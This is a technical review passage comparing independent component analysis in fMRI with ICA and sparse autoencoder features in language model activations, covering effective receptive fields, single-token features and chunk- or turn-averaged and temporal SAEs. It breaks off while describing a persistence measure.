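Spatiotemporal ICA is a name for at least two different ideas. One is to look for components that are as independent as possible in both space and time. Suppose PCA has reduced a recording to X ≈ UVᵀ, where U has 144 rows and V has 20,000. As with the faces, an invertible matrix W cancels out of the product:

X ≈ (UW⁻¹)(WVᵀ)

Temporal ICA chooses W to make the time courses (the first bracket) independent, while spatial ICA chooses W to make the maps (the second bracket) independent. Calhoun and colleagues' 2003 overview mentions a method by Stone and colleagues that is designed to optimize both at once. For networks like those in the example above, no W can make both brackets independent, so the result is a compromise. Calhoun and colleagues recommend also running spatial and temporal ICA separately to see which active regions appear under both assumptions.

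The other idea is to change what counts as a sample. In *Exploring spatiotemporal network transitions in task functional MRI*, Scott, Hellyer and colleagues (2014) took ten successive scans from each moment when a task began or ended and placed them side by side to form one large image. Each scan had 23×28×23 voxels, so a joined image had 148,120. With 68 people, two sessions each and eight beginnings or endings per session, there were 1,088 joined images. They then ran ordinary spatial ICA, with the joined images as variables and their voxels as samples.

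Each component from this analysis is a sequence of ten maps covering 7.2 seconds. In one component, the default-mode network became less active as a task began, while a network of frontal and parietal regions became more active. The default-mode network also changed shape over time, which ordinary spatial ICA can't represent because each of its maps is fixed.

As with patches of photographs, the window limits how large a feature can be but doesn't force features to fill it. If activity has no consistent order over time, Scott and colleagues expect each component to be restricted to a single scan. The long components are therefore evidence of regular sequences in the recordings, at least around the start and end of a task.

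### Does ICA select for independence or sparsity?

Daubechies and colleagues argue that Infomax and FastICA, the two most common algorithms, work well on fMRI because they favour sparse maps, and that independence contributes little. They tested this with artificial images of 100×100 pixels. Each source had one rectangle of active pixels, whose values came from a different distribution than those of the background. The algorithms had to recover two sources from two mixtures of them.

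In one example, Daubechies and colleagues used boxes that covered 15% and 20% of the image and shared 3%, which made the sources exactly independent, but both algorithms failed. When the researchers moved one box to remove the overlap, the sources became dependent and both algorithms succeeded. With smaller boxes, which covered 4% and 5%, both algorithms succeeded wherever the boxes were, even with a large overlap.

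Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. They pointed out that a box changes the distribution of the whole source. The medium and large boxes produced distributions with two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero, which violates the assumptions of both algorithms. They then generated new sources that were independent by design and added a fourth, very large box. For these distributions, the kurtosis is highest when the box covers about 95% of the image.

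They also tested ICA-EBM, a more flexible algorithm, and a version of Infomax for light-tailed sources. The errors below run from 0 to 1, and Calhoun and colleagues count anything under 0.1 as good.

| Box | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | Standard Infomax | FastICA | Light-tailed Infomax | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
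| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Calhoun and colleagues consider the very large box decisive because the standard algorithms did best on the least sparse source. This result refutes the claim if sparsity means that few pixels are active. But ICA normally subtracts the mean first, which makes an image that is active in 95% of its pixels look much like a sparse image with the sign reversed. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

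The large boxes are a better counterexample because they cover about half the image, so the sources aren't sparse whichever value counts as zero. Two of the ICA algorithms still separated them almost perfectly, so ICA as a principle doesn't need sparse sources. In another example, Daubechies and colleagues described the sources as Gaussian and credited sparsity for their separation. Calhoun and colleagues are also right that each of these sources was in fact a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis above 3.

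However, Calhoun and colleagues' reply explains the failure with independent boxes better than the success with separated ones. Moving a box doesn't change the distribution of its source, so kurtosis alone can't explain why the algorithms succeeded once the boxes were separated. The new simulations contained only independent sources, so they could not address this. On this point, the reply only notes that researchers already knew ICA could sometimes separate dependent sources.

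Daubechies and colleagues also ran an fMRI experiment in which three people watched two flashing wedges, each covering a third of a disk. In one condition, the wedges overlapped by exactly the amount that made them independent within the disk, but this made at most a marginal difference to ICA's performance. ICA usually did better when the analysis included the whole brain rather than only the voxels that responded to the disk, although the wedges' activity patterns were no longer independent across this larger area.

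Kurtosis could explain this result too. An on/off map that covers a third of the voxels has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, which violates standard Infomax's assumption of heavy tails. If the same active area makes up 2% of the whole brain, the value is 45. The experiment is good evidence that exact independence isn't necessary, but it can't separate the effect of sparsity from that of heavy tails.

A narrower version of Daubechies and colleagues' claim still holds. ICA doesn't select for sparsity in general, but its standard fMRI algorithms work best on heavy-tailed maps, which in the brain are mostly maps with small active areas. A noiseless on/off map has negative excess kurtosis when its active area covers between 21% and 79% of the voxels. Failing to find a network of that size with standard spatial ICA is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

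Algorithms that also handle light-tailed distributions would provide a fairer test, but the two sides disagree about how well they work on real recordings. Daubechies and colleagues report that a more flexible algorithm performed poorly on their fMRI data, while Calhoun and colleagues cite later studies in which such algorithms outperformed both Infomax and FastICA.

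## Language model tokens: what ICA and SAEs respond to

Temporal ICA of brain scans has too few samples. Interpretability researchers usually arrange language model activations in the same way, with channels as variables and token positions as samples, but they can get more samples by running the model on more text. GPT-2 Small has 768 channels, so a million token positions give about 1,300 samples per variable.

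*FNF* (2026) reverses the standard arrangement by borrowing spatial ICA from brain imaging and treating neurons like voxels, so its components are sets of neurons that are active together. The evidence on how much text a feature depends on comes from work that uses the standard arrangement.

### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with ICA components, principal components, single channels and random directions in Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 512 channels. They scored 150 features of each kind automatically. GPT-4 read five passages in which a feature was highly active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation at each token of ten other passages, half of them chosen at random. A feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

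SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. ICA, the best alternative, roughly matched the SAE in layer 4, and the SAE had almost no advantage in the last layer.

The comparison was not quite fair, because an SAE feature is off unless its input passes a threshold, whereas an ICA component has some score at every token. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ran a control that kept only the strongest ICA components at each token, as many as the SAE had active. The gap narrowed only slightly. The SAE also had twice as many atoms as the model has channels, but smaller SAEs scored similarly well.

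ICA's slow convergence was a more serious problem. ICA ran on about 4 million activations, while the SAEs in the paper trained on 5 to 50 million. But Liu and Han later got good results with one million, so the amount of data may have mattered less than how the algorithm was set up.

The scores may also favour local features. Each passage had only 64 tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues mention that language models sometimes miss patterns that centre on the previous or next token. A feature for a single word is easier to describe under these conditions than one for the topic of a long document. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a method finds more of what the network represents.

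Some features in the paper also show that the highlighted token can be misleading. Three SAE features fired on apostrophes, but one responded more to contexts like "I'll" and another to contexts like "don't". The model reads from left to right, so at the apostrophe these two features can depend only on the text up to that point.

### Fitting ICA to a million tokens

In June 2026, Liu and Han published a much more careful attempt to use ICA on language models. They recorded one million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and processed each layer in three steps:

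1. Divide each activation by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Subtract the mean and whiten the result.
3. Use FastICA to find the rotation that makes the scores as non-Gaussian as possible.

The first step, which Liu and Han call row normalization, made the algorithm more stable. It raised the number of GPT-2's 12 layers that met the strict convergence test from two to eight. That test requires every component to stop changing. Liu and Han also accepted a layer if 95% of its components had stopped changing, which brought the total to ten. For the remaining two layers, they halved the number of components until the fit succeeded.

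Row normalization removes variation in the length of the activations, which could otherwise give every direction heavy tails, as variation in contrast does for images. After normalization, the heavy tails were specific to particular directions. Random directions had an excess kurtosis close to zero, while the atoms of public SAEs had more and the ICA components had the most.

They are also unlikely to be an accident of the sample, as they might have been for the faces. There, a filter aimed at a single typical photograph could reach an excess kurtosis of about 92. With 768 channels and a million tokens, a filter aimed at one typical token reaches only

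768²/1,000,000 ≈ 0.6

Liu and Han later drew 50 GPT-2 components at random, and all but one had an excess kurtosis of at least 3.

### How much text a component needs

A heavy-tailed component might respond to a word, a phrase or the topic of a document. To tell these apart, Liu and Han defined the effective receptive field (ERF) of a component by the following procedure:

1. Find the token position where the component's score is largest in absolute value, and note its sign.
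2. Collect the positions where the score has the same sign and is more than half as large. There are usually about 20.
3. For each position, run the model on that token alone, then on the last two tokens, the last three and so on, up to 11.
4. Stop as soon as the component is among the 15 with the largest absolute scores and has its original sign. The number of tokens used is the ERF for this position. If the component never returns, count it as 11.
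5. Average over the positions.

One GPT-2 component responds to the word "after". It scores about −22 at this word in ordinary sentences, but only −1 if "when" replaces it. The response returns when the input is "after" alone, so the component's ERF is 1. A Gemma component that responds to references back to one of two alternatives needs 8.6 tokens on average.

Most components in the early layers need only the token itself, but some already use context. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, the ICA Lens project's web page, describes the later layers as mixtures, in which more components need a phrase or a longer context but many still respond to single tokens. The components with the widest receptive fields are often most common in the middle layers.

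In the first three layers of Gemma and Qwen, 12 of the 14 components that Liu and Han sampled for inspection had an ERF of 1. In the last ten layers of Gemma, only four of the 22 sampled components had an ERF of 1, and nine needed more than four tokens on average.

This is good evidence that ICA finds more than word detectors in text. The method was the same at every layer, so the change with depth must come largely from the activations. However, some layers had fewer components than others. With faces, fewer components gave broader patterns, so differences between layers may partly reflect the number of components.

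### Labels for 150 components

Liu and Han also had expert annotators label 50 random components from each model. The annotators looked at strong, middling and weak examples, proposed a label, and tested it on sentences that should or should not activate the component. They were highly confident in 127 of the 150 labels and could not interpret eight components. The table below shows the types they assigned.

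| Type | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 23 | 15 | 16 | 54 |
| Phrase | 8 | 11 | 14 | 33 |
| Form, such as an initial letter | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Sentence | 5 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| Global, long-range, position or sophisticated | 6 | 13 | 6 | 25 |

About two thirds of the components with a type responded to words, forms or phrases. The last row is a mixed group. "Global" components reflect the genre or setting of a text, "long-range" components depend on distant words or repetitions, and "sophisticated" components follow a more conditional rule.

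A second expert tested the 127 confident labels with new sentences, fully supported 121 of them and rejected none. However, the second expert started from the first label, so the two did not name the components independently. The revisions also tended to narrow the labels. For instance, "Scientific research, Citation" became the final period of a title in a list of references. Some components that seem to track a subject may instead track one position in a standard format.

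The labels can't confirm the ERF either, because the annotators looked at a component's ERF before deciding how much context to examine. This procedure produces some of the agreement between the two, so the cases where they disagree are more informative.

### Gaming language in three tokens

GPT-2 has a component that the annotators labelled "gaming language" and classified as global. It scored 21.5 on a sentence of advice for players of an online game, and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about a dinner. In another test, it scored 16.4 at the word "by" in a sentence about healers and a tank, and −0.3 in a similar sentence about a manager and a team. Since "by" has nothing to do with games, the component clearly depends on context, but its ERF is only 3.2 tokens.

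Among the sampled Gemma and Qwen components labelled as global, the ERF ranges from 1.2 to 8 tokens. The following table compares the gaming component and two of these with components of other types:

| Component | Type | ERF | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After" (GPT-2) | Word | 1.0 | 298 |
| Turkish language (Gemma) | Global | 1.2 | 28 |
| Gaming language (GPT-2) | Global | 3.2 | 31 |
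| Reference to a spokesperson (GPT-2) | Long-range | 5.3 | 24 |
| UK civic information (Gemma) | Global | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Reference to one of two alternatives (Gemma) | Sophisticated | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Repetition of a prefix (Gemma) | Long-range | 11+ | 19 |

The ERF measures how much text is enough to activate a component, which can be much less than the text that influences it. One word is enough to recognize Turkish, and a few tokens around a word like "jungler" may be enough to recognize a game forum, even though the rest of the page contains more evidence. Similarly, a person could recognize a face from one eye and still have a representation of the whole face. A small ERF therefore doesn't show that a component ignores the rest of the text.

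The choice of examples also lowers the ERF, because the procedure uses only a component's strongest activations, and these probably occur where the clues are most concentrated. At a word like "by", the component may depend on tokens further back.

The criterion for recovery can also be too lenient. One GPT-2 component responds to scientific references and scored −9.5 and −16.0 on two of them. The annotators also wrote an ordinary sentence about a citation as a control, which should not activate the component. It scored only −2.1, but the component still ranked 14th with the right sign, so the control would have counted as a recovery.

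For other components, the criterion is too strict. The embedding layer assigns each token a fixed vector before the model looks at any context, so an ERF above 1 should be impossible there. One of Gemma's embedding components nevertheless has an ERF of 1.7. A likely reason is that in about 7% of its examples the component was never in the top 15, whatever the length of the text, and the procedure counted these as 11:

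0.93 · 1 + 0.07 · 11 = 1.7

Because the ERF is capped at 11 tokens, a component that needs 12 tokens and one that needs a whole chapter both score 11. Averages can also be ambiguous. A component that needs one token in half of its examples and scores 11 in the rest has an ERF of 6, as does one that always needs six tokens.

So the ERF is most useful for comparing large groups of components, such as the early and late layers of a model. The *Future projects* section of ICA Lens calls the ERF a useful heuristic and suggests testing its robustness and comparing criteria for recovery. The reverse experiment, which keeps the last few tokens and replaces everything before them, would also help. If this changed the gaming component's score, the component would be using more than three tokens.

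### Why rare signals tend to be local

Components with higher kurtosis tended to have smaller ERFs, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so if these are mostly local in text, ICA should favour local features.

As with the bars, the kurtosis of an on/off component depends only on how often it is on, so it doesn't directly measure the amount of context. A word that makes up 0.3% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 328, while a genre that covers 10% of tokens has one of 5.1. But a genre that covers only 0.3% of tokens also has an excess kurtosis of 328, even if recognizing it takes a full page.

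The correlation is therefore a property of text, which has many rare words and topics that usually last for a while. Exceptions are easy to find. A Gemma component for the word "get" has an ERF of 1 and an excess kurtosis of only 4.4, while one for citation markers has an ERF of 7.5 and an excess kurtosis of 94.

Part of the correlation may also come from how Liu and Han measured the ERF. After whitening, all components have the same variance, so one with an excess kurtosis near zero rarely has a score that stands out. It can therefore miss the top 15, which raises its ERF. The embedding component with the impossible ERF of 1.7 had an excess kurtosis of 0.2. Three Qwen components that the annotators could not interpret had an excess kurtosis of 0.5 and ERFs of 4.6, 7.4 and 7.5. These may be noise rather than features that need a lot of context. Recomputing the correlation without low-kurtosis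 components would show how much of it remains.

Cunningham and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between a feature's kurtosis and its interpretability score (0.24 in their text, 0.15 in a table). Liu and Han suggest that locality explains it, because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe from a few examples. This explanation is plausible and strengthens the suspicion that automatic scoring is biased toward local features, but Liu and Han present the relationship only as a correlation.

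SAEs also tend to learn rare signals, because their training penalizes every active feature. But they learn some common ones too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies SAE features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and argues that they are real features.

### ICA and SAE activations on the same sentence

Liu and Han compared the two methods on a sentence about a woman who stops at a bank to deposit a check and withdraw cash. For GPT-2, they picked the strongest ICA component and the strongest SAE feature at each token, and plotted their activations across the whole sentence. The SAE features mostly peaked at one token or a short span. Several ICA components changed more smoothly. One that the annotators had labelled financial stayed active around "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

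This suggests that SAE features are more local than ICA components, but the evidence is thin. The comparison uses one sentence for all three models, and Liu and Han judged the plots by eye, without a statistic for the length of the activations. They didn't calculate an ERF for the SAE features either.

SAE and ICA activations would look different even if they followed the same concept, because an SAE sets weak activations to exactly zero while ICA scores vary continuously. Thresholding the financial component might leave only a few separate peaks. A feature that fires on separate tokens can also still depend on context, as the apostrophe features show.

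GPT-2 has 768 channels, so ICA can also return at most 768 components, while the SAE in this comparison had more than 29,000 features. If there are too few components to give each financial word its own, one component has to cover many of them, whereas a large SAE can have one feature for deposits and another for cash.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found in *Tokenized SAEs* that features in larger SAEs respond to fewer tokens. They ran GPT-2 on each token in its vocabulary separately and counted how many tokens strongly activated each feature. The result matches those for images, where more components gave smaller patches of a face and more neurons gave more local edges. Comparing ICA with an SAE that has only 768 features would be fairer, and might remove much of the difference between the two methods.

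The directions found by the two methods overlap only partly. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE atom with the highest cosine similarity. Most components had a moderately similar atom. The best cosine was 0.75 for a GPT-2 component that responds to conditional repetition, 0.44 for the "after" component, and 0.10 for one that responds to "water". The best match among about 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15, so no single SAE atom corresponds to the "water" component.

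### One component per dimension

ICA can find at most as many components as a layer has dimensions. This is too few to give each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary its own component, let alone every topic. If a layer contains more features than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, ICA has to leave some out or combine them. So if ICA does not find a feature, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

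ICA sometimes returned fewer components than the limit allows. A full fit of a Gemma layer has 2,304 components, but the 47 that the annotators sampled from Gemma's layers are all numbered below 900, so most of these fits probably had at most half of the possible components. This may be one reason why Gemma had 13 components in the global and long-range group, while each of the other models had six.

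*ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* describes a later fit with all 2,304 components at each of Gemma's 26 layers. The algorithm ran for exactly 50 iterations at every layer, which suggests that it stopped because it reached a fixed limit, not because the components had settled. Repeating the ERF measurements on this version would show whether the additional components are mostly local.

Liu and Han also suggest using overcomplete versions of ICA, or fitting ICA to several collections of text and combining the results. The choice of text would then influence which features appear. For example, a million tokens of legal documents might produce components for types of court case that are rare in a general collection.

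### Why many SAE features respond to single tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm also tested how much text it takes to activate SAE features, using a widely used public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They found that 76% of the features activated on at least one token shown by itself. This is well above the 32% of sampled Gemma and Qwen components with an ERF of 1, but the tests differ. Dooms and Wilhelm looked for any token that activates a feature, while the ERF is measured on the examples that activate a component most strongly. A feature for financial language would pass their test if "bank" alone activated it slightly.

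Dooms and Wilhelm offer two explanations for this result. One is that the activations mostly reflect the last few tokens. When they ran GPT-2 on only the last three tokens of a text, the final activation was similar to the one for the full text, even in deep layers. ICA and SAEs both work with these activations, so their features are local partly because the activations are. The rest of the text may still matter, since a document's topic could change only a small part of each activation and still affect what the model predicts.

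The other explanation is that some short sequences are extremely common. In the text Dooms and Wilhelm studied, many occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. An SAE can reduce its average error considerably by dedicating features to them. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

They tested this by giving the SAE a separate way to represent the current token t:

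x̂ = As + c + ℓ(t)

Here ℓ(t) is a learned vector that the SAE looks up in a table. The sparsity penalty doesn't apply to ℓ(t), so the features in s no longer have to represent the token itself. Fewer than 5% of the features then responded strongly to any single token. In a small blind rating from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meanings), the average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0. The new SAEs also needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction error.

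This is the clearest evidence that an SAE's design affects how local its features are, because the model and the type of text stayed the same. It also shows that the activations contain more than token identity. A standard SAE uses much of its dictionary for single tokens because this reduces its error efficiently, and the proportion of such features is a poor measure of their importance to the model.

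Stricter definitions of a single-token feature give much smaller numbers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked at the 20 strongest activations of each feature. They required that at least 60% of these fall on the same complete word and that the strongest activation exceed the second by a wide margin:

(v₁ − v₂)/v₁ ≥ 0.3

Only 364 of the features Cho and colleagues examined in GPT-2 Small passed, and 91% of those were in layer 0. They report the 364 as 1.48% of features, but they divide the count for all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. The share of all 294,912 features is 0.12%.

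The margin makes this a poor estimate of how many features are local. A perfect detector for "after" would respond about equally to every "after", so v₁ and v₂ would be almost the same and the detector would fail the test. Dropping only the requirement for complete words raises the count from 364 to 4,227. The concentration in layer 0 is more convincing because it agrees with the ICA results for early layers.

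With the same test, Cho and colleagues found almost no single-token features in LlamaScope, another family of SAEs. When they instead compared the atoms with the model's token embeddings, they found 2,872. The apparent number of local features can therefore vary considerably with both the SAE and the test.

Even features that researchers select for their connection to reasoning can depend on particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that between 30% and 78% of its top-ranked features depended heavily on a few tokens, with the proportion varying by model, layer and text collection. A feature that is active during reasoning may only be responding to words such as "therefore".

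In layer 8 of GPT-2, Dooms and Wilhelm found a minority of SAE features that did not activate on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. They describe these features as having more interesting meanings than the rest. A standard SAE can evidently learn features that need a longer context, even though it is trained on each token position as a separate sample.

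## Longer stretches of text as the unit of analysis

A standard SAE trains on each token separately, so it learns nothing from two tokens being in the same paragraph. Between November 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four designs that use this information. Two train the SAE on averages over many tokens, and the other two still use single tokens but connect each token's code to the codes before it.

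### The case against single tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, argue that wording and formatting compete with meaning for the few atoms that a token-level SAE can use at each position. One of their examples is backtracking, in which someone drops a plan and tries another. A feature for the word "wait" would miss descriptions of backtracking that don't use the word, and would activate on a sign with instructions to wait by a door, but it may still help to reconstruct activations.

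Wang and colleagues tested the argument on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They trained SAEs with 65,536 atoms on a billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. One was a standard BatchTopK SAE, which keeps an average of 128 features active per sample. Another, called Mean-Chunk, had the same design but was trained on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. For 1,000 random features from each SAE, a language model read ten passages that strongly activated the feature and judged whether at least six shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. It found such a concept for 17.2% of the standard features and 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features.

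A second test compared one backtracking feature from each SAE. A language model rewrote the test passages, keeping the backtracking but removing the usual cue words. The Mean-Chunk feature detected backtracking in 66% of the rewritten passages, and the standard feature detected it in under 5%.

The first result is fairly good evidence, because the model, the text and the size of the dictionary stayed the same. However, the judge saw whole passages without activation values, so it could easily miss a concept that appears in only one sentence. Wang and colleagues also scored written descriptions of features, using instructions to look for a pattern shared by whole passages and not for a trigger token. This procedure favours global features, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' scoring may have favoured local ones.

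The second comparison is less fair to the token-level SAEs. The rewritten passages left out the words that had triggered the token-level features, and other passages contained those words without any backtracking. The test also used only one feature per SAE, so other token-level features might have tracked backtracking better. The 66% is more informative by itself, since it shows that at least one Mean-Chunk feature doesn't need the usual words.

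### What averaging does to a feature

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens. A brief feature fires on one token with strength 10, and a steady feature fires on every token with strength 1. The brief feature contributes 10/200 = 0.05 to the average, and the steady one contributes 1. If the atoms are orthogonal and have unit length, leaving out a feature adds the square of its contribution to the error.

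| | Brief feature | Steady feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weights needed to code every token | 1 | 200 |
| Squared error removed per weight | 100 | 1 |
| Weights needed to code the average | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error removed per weight | 0.0025 | 1 |

For a token-level SAE with a limited number of active features, each use of the brief feature reduces error much more than each use of the steady feature. When the activations are averaged over a longer stretch of text, the steady feature removes 400 times as much error as the brief one. The underlying activations are the same in both cases, so which feature is worth including in the dictionary depends on whether the samples are single tokens or averages.

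Some local features survive averaging. A word that occurs ten times with strength 10 contributes 0.5 to the average, so common words and repeated names can still matter. A feature that is equally strong in every passage needs no atom, because the constant c can represent it. Averaging therefore favours features that are spread over a passage but differ between passages, such as topic, style or language.

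In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes in a signal and removes fast ones. Averaging over 200 tokens shrinks fluctuations that are independent from token to token by a factor of √200, or about 14.

Averages also need a different dictionary from single tokens. If the code for each of the 200 tokens contains 20 atoms, the code for their average can contain up to 4,000. Atoms that give sparse codes for single tokens may therefore give a dense code for the average.

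### Averages over turns

Der and colleagues averaged activations over each turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. Otherwise they trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE:

minimize ‖x̄ − x̂(x̄)‖², where x̄ = (1/n) Σₜ xₜ

Here n is the number of tokens in the turn and x̂(x̄) is the reconstruction from the code of x̄. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and the text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The SAE had 32,768 atoms, and about 128 were active per turn. The same conversations provided 266 million samples for a per-token SAE but only 1.58 million turn averages.

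They also trained a nested SAE, which has to rebuild single tokens with all its atoms and the turn average with only half of them:

minimize Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂(xₜ)‖² + α‖x̄ − x̂ₕ(x̄)‖²

The subscript h marks the half used for averages, and α was 1 in the main experiments. The table shows the squared error divided by the squared length of the activations, so always predicting zero would score 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
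|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged SAE does worse than predicting zero on single tokens. The per-token SAE also does poorly on averages, as one would expect if single tokens and averages need different atoms. The nested SAE does nearly as well as the better of the other two SAEs on both single tokens and averages.

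Der and colleagues had a language model summarize 2,000 turns under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and structure. A judge then compared lists of feature descriptions with the summaries. The turn-averaged list described the turns more fully, winning 87.9% of its comparisons with four alternatives, two from the per-token SAE and two from the nested SAE. But averaging lost details that set a turn apart from others. When the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten from the feature descriptions alone, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the best per-token list.

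The result on descriptions depends somewhat on the judge. Three of the four configurations favoured the turn-averaged list, but in the fourth it won 49.1% of the time, no better than chance. It also scored slightly higher in a comparison based on text embeddings (0.663, compared with 0.647 for the better per-token list).

In one example, an assistant falsely states that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active features for wrong answers to such puzzles, while the per-token SAE's active features were only for digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues selected their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast. If chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong, the turn-averaged features may be detecting the type of puzzle rather than the mistake.

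### Averages over chunks, and predicting the next one

Mean-Chunk uses the same loss as the turn-averaged SAE, but on ordinary text. Its passages, or chunks, are 198 tokens long on average, almost the length in the example above. Wang and colleagues point out that averaging still preserves some surface details, so they designed a second version, Cross-Chunk, to remove more of them. It takes the averages m₁ and m₂ of two neighbouring chunks and has to predict each from the other:

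minimize ½(‖x̂(m₁) − m₂‖² + ‖x̂(m₂) − m₁‖²)

The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the text of one doesn't affect the activations from the other. A topic that both chunks share helps predict one from the other, but a name that appears ten times in one chunk affects only that chunk's average and doesn't help predict a neighbour that never mentions it.

A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines both tasks:

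minimize [‖x̂(m₁) − m₁‖²/b₁ + α‖x̂ₕ(m₁) − m₂‖²/b₂] / (1 + α)

All the atoms reconstruct the chunk itself, and half of them also predict the neighbouring chunk. The constants b₁ and b₂ are the errors from always guessing the overall average, and they put the two tasks on the same scale. With α = 0.25, reconstruction has 80% of the weight.

Cross-Chunk was best at matching chunks from the same document. Each search had 749 candidates, and the correct one shared few words with the query. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct chunk in the top five in 77.0% of searches, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. But this task closely resembles what Cross-Chunk was trained to do.

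Classifying scientific papers is a more independent test. Wang and colleagues took the codes of papers from eight fields and counted how many of each paper's ten closest neighbours came from the same field. The share was 70.6% for Cross-Chunk, 66.7% for the standard SAE and 66.6% for Mean-Chunk. Averaging alone made no difference, so the improvement came from predicting the neighbouring chunk. However, token-level SAEs did better in economics and mathematics.

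Mean-Chunk reconstructs 93.8% of the variance of chunk averages. Predicting a neighbour is much harder, and even a dense network without a sparsity limit explained only 68% of the variance. Neither number measures how much of the single-token activations is preserved. Mean-Chunk represents a typical chunk with 128 weights, whereas a token-level SAE would use about 25,000. The average also doesn't show what each token contributed.

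### Agreement between adjacent tokens

Temporal SAEs keep a code for every token. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the idea that meaning changes slowly over a text while grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the features for slowly changing, high-level information and train with three terms:

minimize ‖x − x̂ₕ‖² + ‖x − x̂‖² + αL

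The reconstruction x̂ₕ uses only the high-level features, and x̂ uses all of them. Without L, this is a Matryoshka SAE, in which a small group of features has to work by itself before the rest add detail. The term L makes the high-level codes of adjacent tokens similar. For a batch of N pairs, let uᵢ be the high-level code at a token and vᵢ the code at the token before it. Half of L is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log[exp(sim(uᵢ, vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(uᵢ, vⱼ))]

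where sim is cosine similarity, and the other half swaps the roles of u and v. The numerator rewards agreement within a pair. The denominator penalizes agreement with tokens from other pairs, since otherwise the SAE could satisfy L by giving every token the same high-level code.

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B on text from the Pile, with about 16,000 features and 20 active per token, and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The Temporal SAEs lost little reconstruction accuracy. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK and 75% for Matryoshka.

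The high-level features changed more smoothly from token to token. On a measure of the largest jumps, where lower is smoother, they scored 0.10 on Gemma, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding Matryoshka features. But the remaining features became less smooth (0.15 compared with 0.12), and the average over all features was 0.13, the same as for BatchTopK. The extra term seems to have sorted features by smoothness more than it made the dictionary smoother as a whole.

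To test what information the codes contain, Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the codes of exam questions. Temporal SAEs made it easier to predict a question's subject and which question a token came from, with little or no loss in predicting the token's part of speech.

Later comparisons were less favourable. A Temporal SAE scored 16.8% on Wang and colleagues' measure of high-level features, slightly below BatchTopK. Der and colleagues also question the assumption behind the loss, because in their experience conceptual features often fire at scattered positions, not on adjacent tokens. A loss on adjacent tokens discourages this scattered activity, whereas an average can include it.

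### Sentences from different documents

Before changing the SAE, it helps to know whether ordinary features persist at all. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, whose losses ignore the order of tokens. Let p(t) be the size of the activation at token t along a feature's atom. The persistence after τ tokens is

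R(τ) = (E[p(t+τ) | on at t] − E[p]) / (E[p(t) | on at t] − E[p])

where "on at t" means that the feature was active at token t. R is 1 if the signal is still at full strength τ tokens later, and 0 if it has returned to its usual level.

To separate continuity within a sentence from continuity across a document, Luo and colleagues built a control by combining sentences from different Pile documents. Neighbouring sentences never came from the same source, so the text made sense only within each sentence.

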